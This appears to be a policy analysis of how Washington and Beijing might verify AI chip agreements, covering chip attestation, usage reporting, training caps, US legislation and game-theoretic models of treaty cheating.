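The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require declarations and visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The Bush administration made the decision without a Senate vote, although Mahley doubted that the United States could ratify the text.

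His speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), explains why he thought the chemical model would not work for biological weapons. A limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant is therefore suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide reliable evidence.

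He also thought visits could harm innocent sites. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country at the talks, and declarations might reveal what it could and could not defend against. A drug factory's capacity could reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment could show how it kept costs down. If the company covered its equipment to protect these secrets, a competitor or hostile government might claim it was hiding a weapon. The main American drug lobby had opposed routine visits for similar reasons.

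Some delegations also wanted the members to abolish separate export controls on biological technology once the protocol took effect. Mahley called efforts to weaken existing tools against the spread of weapons "flatly unacceptable." Beijing's complaints about chip controls could lead to the same argument.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) disputed Mahley's reasoning and called the decision a "huge mistake." Mahley acknowledged that the draft already included several American demands, and that other countries could in theory abuse some of the conditions Washington needed for ratification, though he argued that any abuse would be obvious. Even if Washington had accepted the inspections, the delegations that wanted an end to export controls might have blocked an agreement.

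### How chips compare

Chipmakers have less to gain than the chemical companies did, unless negotiators create a benefit for them. Matching features on Huawei's chips would only keep Nvidia from losing customers. Negotiators could offer chipmakers more by copying the chemical convention's trade rule, so that members bought AI chips only from companies in member countries. Nvidia might also support a deal that gave it better access to China, but Washington would have to loosen export controls, which it wants to keep out of AI talks.

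The hyperscalers' position is more like that of the drug companies. A matching deal would not obviously bring them new customers, and Mahley's point about factory capacity also applies to their usage reports. Attestation would reveal much less than those reports, so the hyperscalers would have less reason to oppose it.

Large data centres, like the chemical plants that Mahley considered suitable for inspection, are much easier to find than biological laboratories. His objection is stronger for small groups of chips, which are easy to hide. A deal limited to very large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one covering every use of a powerful model.

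Secret work would be harder to separate from civilian work in AI than in the nuclear industry. Civilian nuclear plants and weapons factories are mostly different places, so the government could leave the weapons factories off its list. Cloud companies also run separate data centres for classified work, and negotiators could exempt those. But the nuclear exclusion did not weaken the treaty's limits, because the United States was allowed to make weapons at the excluded sites. Under a cap on AI training, an unlimited exclusion would let both governments break the rules, so they might need a fixed allowance of exempt chips. Washington would then have to give up the discretion it kept in all three agreements it accepted.

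At nuclear sites, American officials planned to keep secrets from inspectors by covering equipment, closing doors and turning off computers. Some of these protections would not work well in a data centre. If the computers were turned off, inspectors could not check what the computers were doing. Harack's checking software, which releases only an agreed answer, would work better.

An international body that let countries reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA does, would probably be easier for Congress to accept than visits by Chinese officials, and it would suit Beijing's preference for the United Nations. In 1967 American officials cited this right to reassure West Germany, which feared that the IAEA would send Soviet spies. The United States itself rejected about ten inspectors in the decade before 2004. Preparing for inspections could also improve American security. Ronald Lehman, a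 former director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that preparations for chemical inspections had uncovered weaknesses in counter-intelligence that the government needed to fix anyway.

The comparison is weakest for caps, because AI chips are general-purpose and matter much more to American growth than the materials in the earlier agreements. Uranium and the ingredients of nerve gas have a limited range of uses, whereas the same AI chip can be used to design a drug, answer a customer's question or train a dangerous model. American nuclear plants supplied electricity to one in five homes and businesses in 2004, but safeguards never limited how much they could generate. The chemical convention left companies free to expand their ordinary business. A cap on computing power could restrict a legal industry's growth, and Washington accepted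 no such limit in these cases. The cases are better evidence that it would accept attestation and limited usage reports.

Judging by these precedents, even modest duties could take a long time to come into force. If Washington and Beijing announced an attestation agreement in 2027 and moved as slowly as Washington did with its two nuclear agreements, it would take effect between about 2037 and 2040. Several generations of chips would have been replaced by then. Companies could add attestation hardware during the legal process, as many already do for their customers, but inspectors would still need legal permission to use it.

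America's allies might press for equal treatment before China does. Nvidia's new checks apply to cloud companies based outside the United States, and the Chip Security Act would cover chips that American companies send abroad. Foreign companies could complain, as West Germany's nuclear industry did, that they have to accept checks their American competitors avoid. Washington could respond as Johnson did, by extending the checks to data centres at home. That would bring attestation to much of the American industry without a deal with Beijing.

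## Which obligations Washington might accept now

Congress is close to requiring security checks on American AI chips abroad, but no federal law appears to require data centres in the United States to attest to their chips, report their computing use or stay under a cap. Of these three duties, attestation has the most support, though so far mainly as a way to stop smuggling. The Biden administration introduced a form of usage reporting, but Trump revoked it. Caps have a few supporters in Congress but face opposition in the White House.

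### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

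The bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed a revised text in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers advanced chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network switches. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any of these chips exported or transferred abroad.

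That mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose on-site audits, location pings, periodic statements from an American company that it can account for all its chips, or any other method that convincingly shows nobody has diverted them. The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographically signed reports from hardware. The act could therefore become law without adding much to the kind of attestation that a matching deal needs.

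The June text is also weaker than the March version the committee approved. As Rehman quotes it, the March version required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable." Huizenga's amendment requires them only as far as they fit Commerce's own recommendations. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need new hardware, or to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States.

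One clause is close in logic to matching obligations. Commerce could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its export-control powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips free of the same rules. Enough foreign sales of untracked Huawei chips could help justify removing the tracking from Nvidia's. A deal that required tracking on Huawei's exports would remove that justification.

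### The 2027 defence bill

Huizenga's amendment apparently never reached a vote in the full House. The House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, lists only one proposal under his name, which concerns a defence partnership with Australia and Britain. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk.

The act had another chance in the Senate, where leaders planned by mid-July to include it in a package of amendments to their own defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment.

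Chalfant (2026) reported in August, in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, that the White House and the tech industry opposed all three bills. Yet Huizenga had said the Chip Security Act directly supported the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The White House had won a similar fight a year earlier over the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority access to AI chips. Congress left the act out of the 2026 defence bill after reported White House opposition and protests from Nvidia, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025).

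This year a national-security controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, revived the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. The final text, which negotiators had not released as of 4 December, could still change the waiver or the exclusion of chips at home.

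The measures look likely, but not certain, to pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants the military spending. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the next Congress must start again.

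If Trump signs the bill in late December with the June deadlines intact, Commerce would report to Congress in July 2027, propose rules in September and require the first mechanisms by the end of that year. It would study stronger ones by late 2028, but might not require them until late 2030.

### Extending the checks to American data centres

At the hearing with Huang on 3 December, Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three bills, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." A matching deal would also need checks on chips that remain in the United States.

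Congress could not extend the duty to chips used in the United States just by deleting the sentence that excludes them. The duty in Huizenga's text arises when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would still not cover a chip that goes from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas. Lawmakers would have to write a new trigger, such as installing a chip in any data centre above a certain size. They would also have to choose an agency to check the signed reports and decide what happens to an operator whose chips fail.

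They would also need a new political argument. The export bill won every vote in committee because its targets are smugglers and Chinese buyers. A domestic attestation rule would apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so its supporters would probably have to present it as protection against theft and sabotage. That argument already has some appeal. In July the House adopted an amendment directing the Pentagon to assess whether existing security frameworks protect AI data centres from foreign spies, though it passed by voice vote as part of a large group of amendments.

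Government contracts would be a quicker way to start. Federal agencies could require signed hardware reports, known as attestation, from any data centre that runs their AI work, much as they already set security standards for cloud providers. The largest cloud companies sell to the government, and many of their chips can already produce these reports. The requirement would not cover companies that do no federal business, and it would not give Beijing any access. But it would test whether attestation works across hundreds of thousands of chips before anyone had to rely on it in a treaty.

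### Usage reporting

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

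The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at peak speed. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well for American companies, but they would be a poor basis for a matching deal, because an identical Chinese rule might not cover even Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Washington would learn much more from a cluster threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s.

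In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would also have had to describe how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

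It never issued a final version. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal shows that a reporting rule is vulnerable when it rests on a president's order. It is weaker evidence that Republicans would reject every reporting rule, because the platform attacked the whole order, which also dealt with many other subjects, including civil rights and jobs.

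The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Critics said Congress had not meant it for supervising a new technology. The law needs periodic renewal, and Rep. French Hill has proposed renewing it through an amendment to this year's defence bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom. If the powers remain in force, a future president could try to restore the reports without a new act of Congress.

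Other governments have kept similar rules. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training. American companies that sell such models in Europe therefore already report some large training runs to a foreign authority. But the EU is a partner, and the notice covers only a model rather than everything a data centre does.

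The Trump administration has since moved towards more oversight of models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

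Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The argument is strong if a company that refuses to cooperate can expect the treatment Anthropic received. It is weaker as a description of the law, because the order creates no general duty to get approval and two cases are too few to establish a settled system. Outsiders can't easily resolve the question because officials would not disclose how the framework worked, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

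For a matching deal, the secrecy of the framework's terms matters more than whether it is called voluntary, because Beijing could not rely on terms it can't read. The framework also concerns access to finished models before release, whereas usage reports would have to cover the computing used to produce models, including those a company never releases.

Sharing reports with China would raise further legal problems. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosing confidential company information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Huizenga's text applies a confidentiality rule from export-control law, with an exception for releases in the national interest. A president might use either exception to share national totals with Beijing. Companies would probably sue over the sharing of more detailed data, and Congress would be wise to settle the matter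 in a new law.

On-site checks would need legislation too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. Congress wrote a warrant procedure into its law on chemical weapons inspections and could copy it for data centres.

### Caps

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

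Chips could help enforce these bans only indirectly, because counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether the finished model has a forbidden trait. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to detect, because an AI system that is improving another one may run the same kinds of computation as a human researcher's experiments. If Congress passed either ban and wanted China to match it, negotiators would probably have to add a computing limit as a rough substitute.

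Trump said in November that he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence, so he would almost certainly veto the Sanders–Casar bill. His administration's treatment of Anthropic shows that it will sometimes stop a company from offering a particular model. A general limit on training would go much further. Officials could lift the restriction on Anthropic within weeks, and it did not require the company to leave any chips idle.

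Setting the cap high would only delay the problem. The highest training cap in the published proposals is 10²⁷ operations. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100 chips, so at 40% of peak speed it could reach that cap in about 24 days. The cap would therefore soon limit the largest American developers, and raising it enough to avoid this would leave it doing little to slow AI.

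No existing law clearly lets an agency set a general cap on domestic AI training. Congress would have to pass one, and companies that had bought chips for larger runs might demand compensation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by announcing the limit years in advance, before companies built the data centres it would affect.

### Treaty, executive agreement or matching laws

A treaty would give Beijing the clearest sign that both Republicans and Democrats supported the deal, because it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. But a treaty usually doesn't put duties on private companies by itself, so Congress would probably have to pass a separate law for the data centres, giving lawmakers another chance to weaken the inspections.

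Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for a temporary limit on American and Soviet missiles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a majority in the House and the president's signature. This route could suit a cap that also covered military computing, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act allows the government to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way only through a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether an AI chip counts as an armament, but a president who capped the Pentagon's computing on their own authority would risk a lawsuit.

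A president can also make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, within the powers that the Constitution and existing laws provide. Such an agreement might be enough for exchanging the public keys that verify chips, or for sharing a national total, but it would not give the president new power over companies. The next president could easily abandon it, as Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment that the Senate never approved as a treaty.

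Matching domestic laws may be the most practical route. Each country would pass its own law, and its obligations would begin when its government certified that the other's were in force. An American precedent is the tariff act of 1890, which let the president end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that charged unreasonable duties on American products. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *Field v. Clark* (1892). A chip law could require the president to confirm every year that Chinese data centres were still supplying valid reports, and to suspend the American obligation if they were not.

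Even with the two laws, Washington and Beijing would still need a written understanding about inspectors, file formats and what counts as a violation. But most of the obligations would come from domestic law, which American companies and courts know how to handle. To end the American obligations, a future president would also need Congress to repeal the law, unless it gave the president a broad waiver like the one in Huizenga's text.

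Congress can obstruct any of these routes by restricting how agencies spend their money. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China unless Congress authorises the work or officials certify, among other things, that the work poses no security risk. Lawmakers who disliked a chip deal could put a similar condition on the Commerce Department's funding.

The current defence bill would create a different obstacle. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it became law in December, the ban would last until at least June 2028. The president could then offer much less relief from export controls, which is Beijing's most persistent demand.

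### What allies would have to agree to

Washington could make Nvidia responsible for basic attestation, even though Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design, because Nvidia designs the security features and signs the firmware. Huizenga's text takes this approach by exempting companies that only manufacture chips.

Factory checks are much harder. If Beijing wanted proof that nobody had tampered with American chips during production, inspectors would have to visit Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory, and Taipei would not welcome Chinese officials in its most valuable factories. An international body might be able to inspect them instead. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member.

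South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They wouldn't have to add governance features, but their sales records could help inspectors count AI chips. If a chip uses eight stacks of memory and the Korean companies ship eight million stacks for it, there should be about a million chips, allowing for spares and defects. A much lower declared total would need an explanation. Seoul would have to let the companies share those records, which would be valuable to competitors.

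Allied chip designers would also have to join, including Britain's Graphcore and South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI. They sell far fewer chips than Nvidia, so leaving them out might do little harm at first. But a strict rule that applied only to American and Chinese designs would give them an advantage and encourage others to enter the market.

A cap would require the most from allies. If the United States limited training at home and Norway or the United Arab Emirates did not, developers could move large training runs to either country. Washington could apply its law to American companies abroad, but it would still need local governments to admit inspectors and allow data to leave the country. Reporting raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and Huizenga's text already directs Commerce to take into account foreign privacy laws that restrict data transfers.

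Washington has some power to make allies cooperate. American export law reaches many foreign products made with American technology, and in 2020 Washington used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The MATCH Act would take a similar approach to chipmaking equipment. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones and require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. China's advanced chip production depends on American and allied technology, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), so allied support would also strengthen Washington's position in talks.

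But running an inspection system for many years takes more cooperation than stopping a shipment. Washington would be pressing allies to give up business in China while it negotiated its own deal with Beijing. The allies might reasonably ask for a role in the talks, or at least for some relief from the export rules once the deal was in force.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which should help bills that place duties on American AI companies. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so many Republicans would have to vote against him.

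Congress can hold hearings without Trump's approval. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with both hearings and subpoenas. Committees could use both to find out how the voluntary framework works and how much computing power the largest companies use. That would produce a little of the information that Biden's order required, though only occasionally and without any outside check.

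A Democratic Congress would not necessarily be friendlier to a deal with Beijing. Warren, who is in line to chair the Banking Committee, wants stricter limits on chip sales to China. Foster is interested in operating licences, but he has also concentrated on keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Lawmakers like these may be willing to regulate American data centres but still refuse to relax export controls in return for Chinese cooperation. Matching laws would suit them better than a broad bargain, because China would get only the same obligation on American chips.

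### Which duty would come first

Attestation is the obligation Washington is most likely to accept. Much of the hardware already exists, the government has its own security reasons to want it, and a signed statement about firmware reveals little about a company's work. Congress could require attestation at home without mentioning China and later allow an exchange of keys with Beijing. But a domestic rule is considerably more likely than an exchange, because many lawmakers would object to giving Chinese officials any role in checking American hardware.

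Usage reporting comes second, with a wider gap in acceptability between reporting to Washington and sharing the reports with China. Washington has already required reports to its own officials, and a future administration could do so again. Washington might agree to share national totals if China shared its own. Sharing detailed reports on companies or sites would meet much stronger resistance, and Congress could easily find it less acceptable than a generous cap.

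Caps should still come last, because a credible cap depends on both of the other duties. Washington couldn't confirm that Chinese developers were staying under a limit without reliable reports of their computing, and it couldn't trust those reports without some assurance about the hardware. A president could announce a limit with Xi Jinping tomorrow, but for several years neither government could properly check whether the other was complying.

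Some events could change this order. If somebody extracted the signing keys from a large number of Nvidia chips, attestation would lose much of its appeal, and off-chip monitoring might replace it. A serious accident involving an AI model could make a temporary limit on training popular before any of the technology was ready, and inspectors and power meters would have to substitute for it. If the final defence bill covered chips in the United States after all, Washington would have its half of a matching deal in law by the end of 2027. A Chinese offer to open some of its own data centres would probably matter more than any of these, because American officials have never had to decide what they would show Beijing in return.

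## Whether a two-sided deal lasts longer than a one-sided inducement

Matching obligations would last only as long as Washington and Beijing both found them worthwhile. The same is true of a one-sided inducement, in which the United States might let China buy Nvidia chips in return for features on Chinese chips alone. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of the two-sided case, the country in the lead may be harder to bring into a deal, and to keep in it, than the country behind.

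### When cheating pays

The model starts with two governments that have already agreed to limit AI. Each can keep the agreement or break it in secret, for example by training a forbidden model at a hidden site. Once the other government finds out, it abandons the limits too, and both race. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to a government while both sides keep it. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
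- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both countries, such as a war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the government that cheats first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. The expected value of cheating is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement holds if this value is below 1.

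Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). A government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount would set U(W) between 2 and 10, and one that only wanted to keep what it has would set it near 1. For the 10% risk, they draw on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those answers allowed for the possibility that governments would cooperate, so Aarne and Petrie assume a higher risk without cooperation.

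With these values, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning stays below 0.74. If two evenly matched countries detected each other's cheating quickly, that chance would stay close to 0.5. Inspections and signed chip reports help by shortening the cheater's head start. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and even a modest head start could make cheating attractive.

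If the danger is great enough, neither side gains by cheating, however likely it is to win. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when P(doom) is above 1/U(W), which is 67% in this example. Their own inequality puts the threshold at 1 − 1/U(W), or 33%, so fear of a race would keep both sides in the deal at a lower P(doom) than they suggest.

### Who needs persuading to join

The same calculation shows whether a government should join the deal, if its chance of winning without one replaces P(W|D). If the United States has an 80% chance and China 20%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to Washington, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. Joining is better for Washington only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Racing is worth only 0.27 to Beijing, so it gains 0.73 by joining.

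The table gives the value of racing under other assumptions, with the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A government should join if the value is below 1.

| Chance of winning without a deal | Winning worth 1.2 | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.44 |

In an equal deal, Beijing might have to offer Washington an inducement, though most discussion assumes the reverse. Aarne and Petrie point out that the country that is behind could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. In the main example, both countries would be better off than in a race if China made a concession that Washington valued at more than 0.08 and Beijing valued at less than 0.73.

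An American lead would also affect whether the deal lasted, though Aarne and Petrie's main case treats the two countries as equals. Quick detection removes the head start a country gains by cheating, but not any lead it had before the deal. If the United States left, it would return to a race it had an 80% chance of winning. Terms too weak to persuade Washington to join would therefore be too weak to persuade it to stay. Cheating would be worthwhile for China only if it raised its chance of winning from 20% to 74%. On these numbers, the United States is more likely to defect than China, although American critics worry mostly about Chinese cheating.

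The two governments may disagree about their odds of winning. If each thought it had an 80% chance, both would stay out of the deal, even though at least one of them was wrong. A reliable count of each other's chips might correct the mistake, but they would probably need a deal to get that count.

### What the model leaves out

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes racing look worse than it is. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government would rather lose to a rival than see AI destroy both countries. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the cheater's chance of winning would have to stay below 0.68, not 0.74. Inspections that expose secrets would also lower the limit. If they reduced the value of the agreement from 1 to 0.9, the original limit of 0.74 would fall to 0.67.

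The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, whereas real governments would have to respond to refused inspections and ambiguous research projects. It also holds the risk of catastrophe fixed, but a cheater certain of winning could slow down and take more care, which would make cheating more attractive when the danger was high.

A deeper disagreement is about what governments want. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, treats many arms races as trust dilemmas, which resemble the assurance dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate than race if it can trust the other to do the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability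 minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses.

That formula leaves out catastrophe, so racing looks attractive almost by definition, but it may describe how some officials think. Aarne and Petrie's inequality shows which description applies. If cheating is worth less than 1 to both governments, they are in a trust dilemma, and better evidence can hold the deal together. Otherwise, even knowing for certain that the other side is complying won't stop a government from leaving.

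The model also leaves out the passage of time, which Gan's model of a pause includes. In his example, China is six months behind when both countries stop. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it could copy less from American models as the gap closed. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later begins with more computing power. A programme started after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7.

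Monitors then have less time to find the programme, so they have to search harder, at greater cost. Cooperation ends when the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the deal, which in his example happens after just under 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last almost 32 months. If the United States needed a month to restart its own work after detecting a violation, cooperation would last less than 15 months.

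In this example, a 32% chance of catching the secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, because a caught cheater loses so much. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and few defence officials would accept that risk.

Gan's dates depend on invented values, so they are not forecasts. The reason for the decline is more convincing, and limiting the growth of computing power would slow that decline.

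### How an inducement loses its hold

A simple comparison shows how an inducement differs. All the numbers in it are invented, purely as an illustration.

Suppose American chips would be worth 10 a year to China if it had no alternative, and China would lose 3 a year, in engineering work and exposed secrets, by putting the features Washington wants on its own chips. Chinese chips can already do some of the same work, so the benefit of American chips is only their extra value over Chinese ones. If the Chinese chips are worth 4 in the first year, 6 in the second and 8 in the third, the benefit falls from 6 to 4 and then to 2. China stops complying in the third year, when the benefit is less than the loss. Washington could keep the benefit above 3 by offering better chips every year, but each offer would give away more of its lead.

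China would stop complying sooner if it received the chips in advance. If the United States delivered three years' worth at once, China would have little reason to keep the features afterwards, beyond its reputation and the hope of another sale.

Under matching duties, China gets continued American restraint, which it can't stockpile. Suppose China values that restraint at 5 a year and the burden of its own duties at 3, so it gains 2 a year by complying. If it secretly dropped its duties, it would gain 5 a year until the United States found out, and nothing after that. With five years of the deal left, China gains more by cheating only if it can hide it for more than two years. With one year left, hiding it for five months would be enough. The chip features matter in both kinds of deal, but in a matching deal they also help enforce it by shortening the time that cheating stays hidden.

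Better Chinese chips would weaken both deals. An inducement stops working once Huawei's chips are good enough to replace Nvidia's, while a matching deal can last until China thinks it would probably win a race (a 74% chance in Aarne and Petrie's example). At even odds in that example, racing would be worth only 0.68 to each country, so both would prefer the deal. An inducement is therefore most valuable to China while it is far behind, and a matching deal is easiest for both governments to accept when they are roughly level.

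However, equal computing power would make China harder to deter. In Gan's example, if China had as much computing power as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

One advantage of an inducement for Washington is that it puts no duties on American data centres. It could work reasonably well for attestation, which is only a small burden on China. A cap would be a much larger burden, so China would probably accept one only in return for an enormous benefit.

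### The H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia's recent sales of H20 and H200 chips to China give some idea of how an inducement would fare, because they show how much Beijing valued American chips and how steadily Washington supplied them. The sales weren't made in exchange for governance features on Chinese chips, so they can't show whether Beijing would honour such a bargain.

In August 2025, a month after Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from such sales. But Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and said large orders never came.

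On 8 December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the H20, and Washington wanted 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, called the offer a concession that would set a harmful precedent for future negotiations. It also noted reports that Beijing planned to limit purchases.

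Beijing did limit them. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Each company could buy up to 75,000 (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

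ByteDance and Tencent then each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in early November, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

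Reports that the licensed chips weren't reaching China were mostly right. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She didn't say whether the halt was permanent or what caused it, so we can't confidently blame either government for it.

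At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the number reportedly in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not have counted most of those chips as sales by late October, or the estimate may be too high.

Beijing was cautious despite Chinese demand for the chips. According to AsiaOne, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Chinese officials reportedly let companies buy limited quantities for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for running finished models. This roughly fits the illustrative comparison, since American chips kept their value only where China lacked a good substitute.

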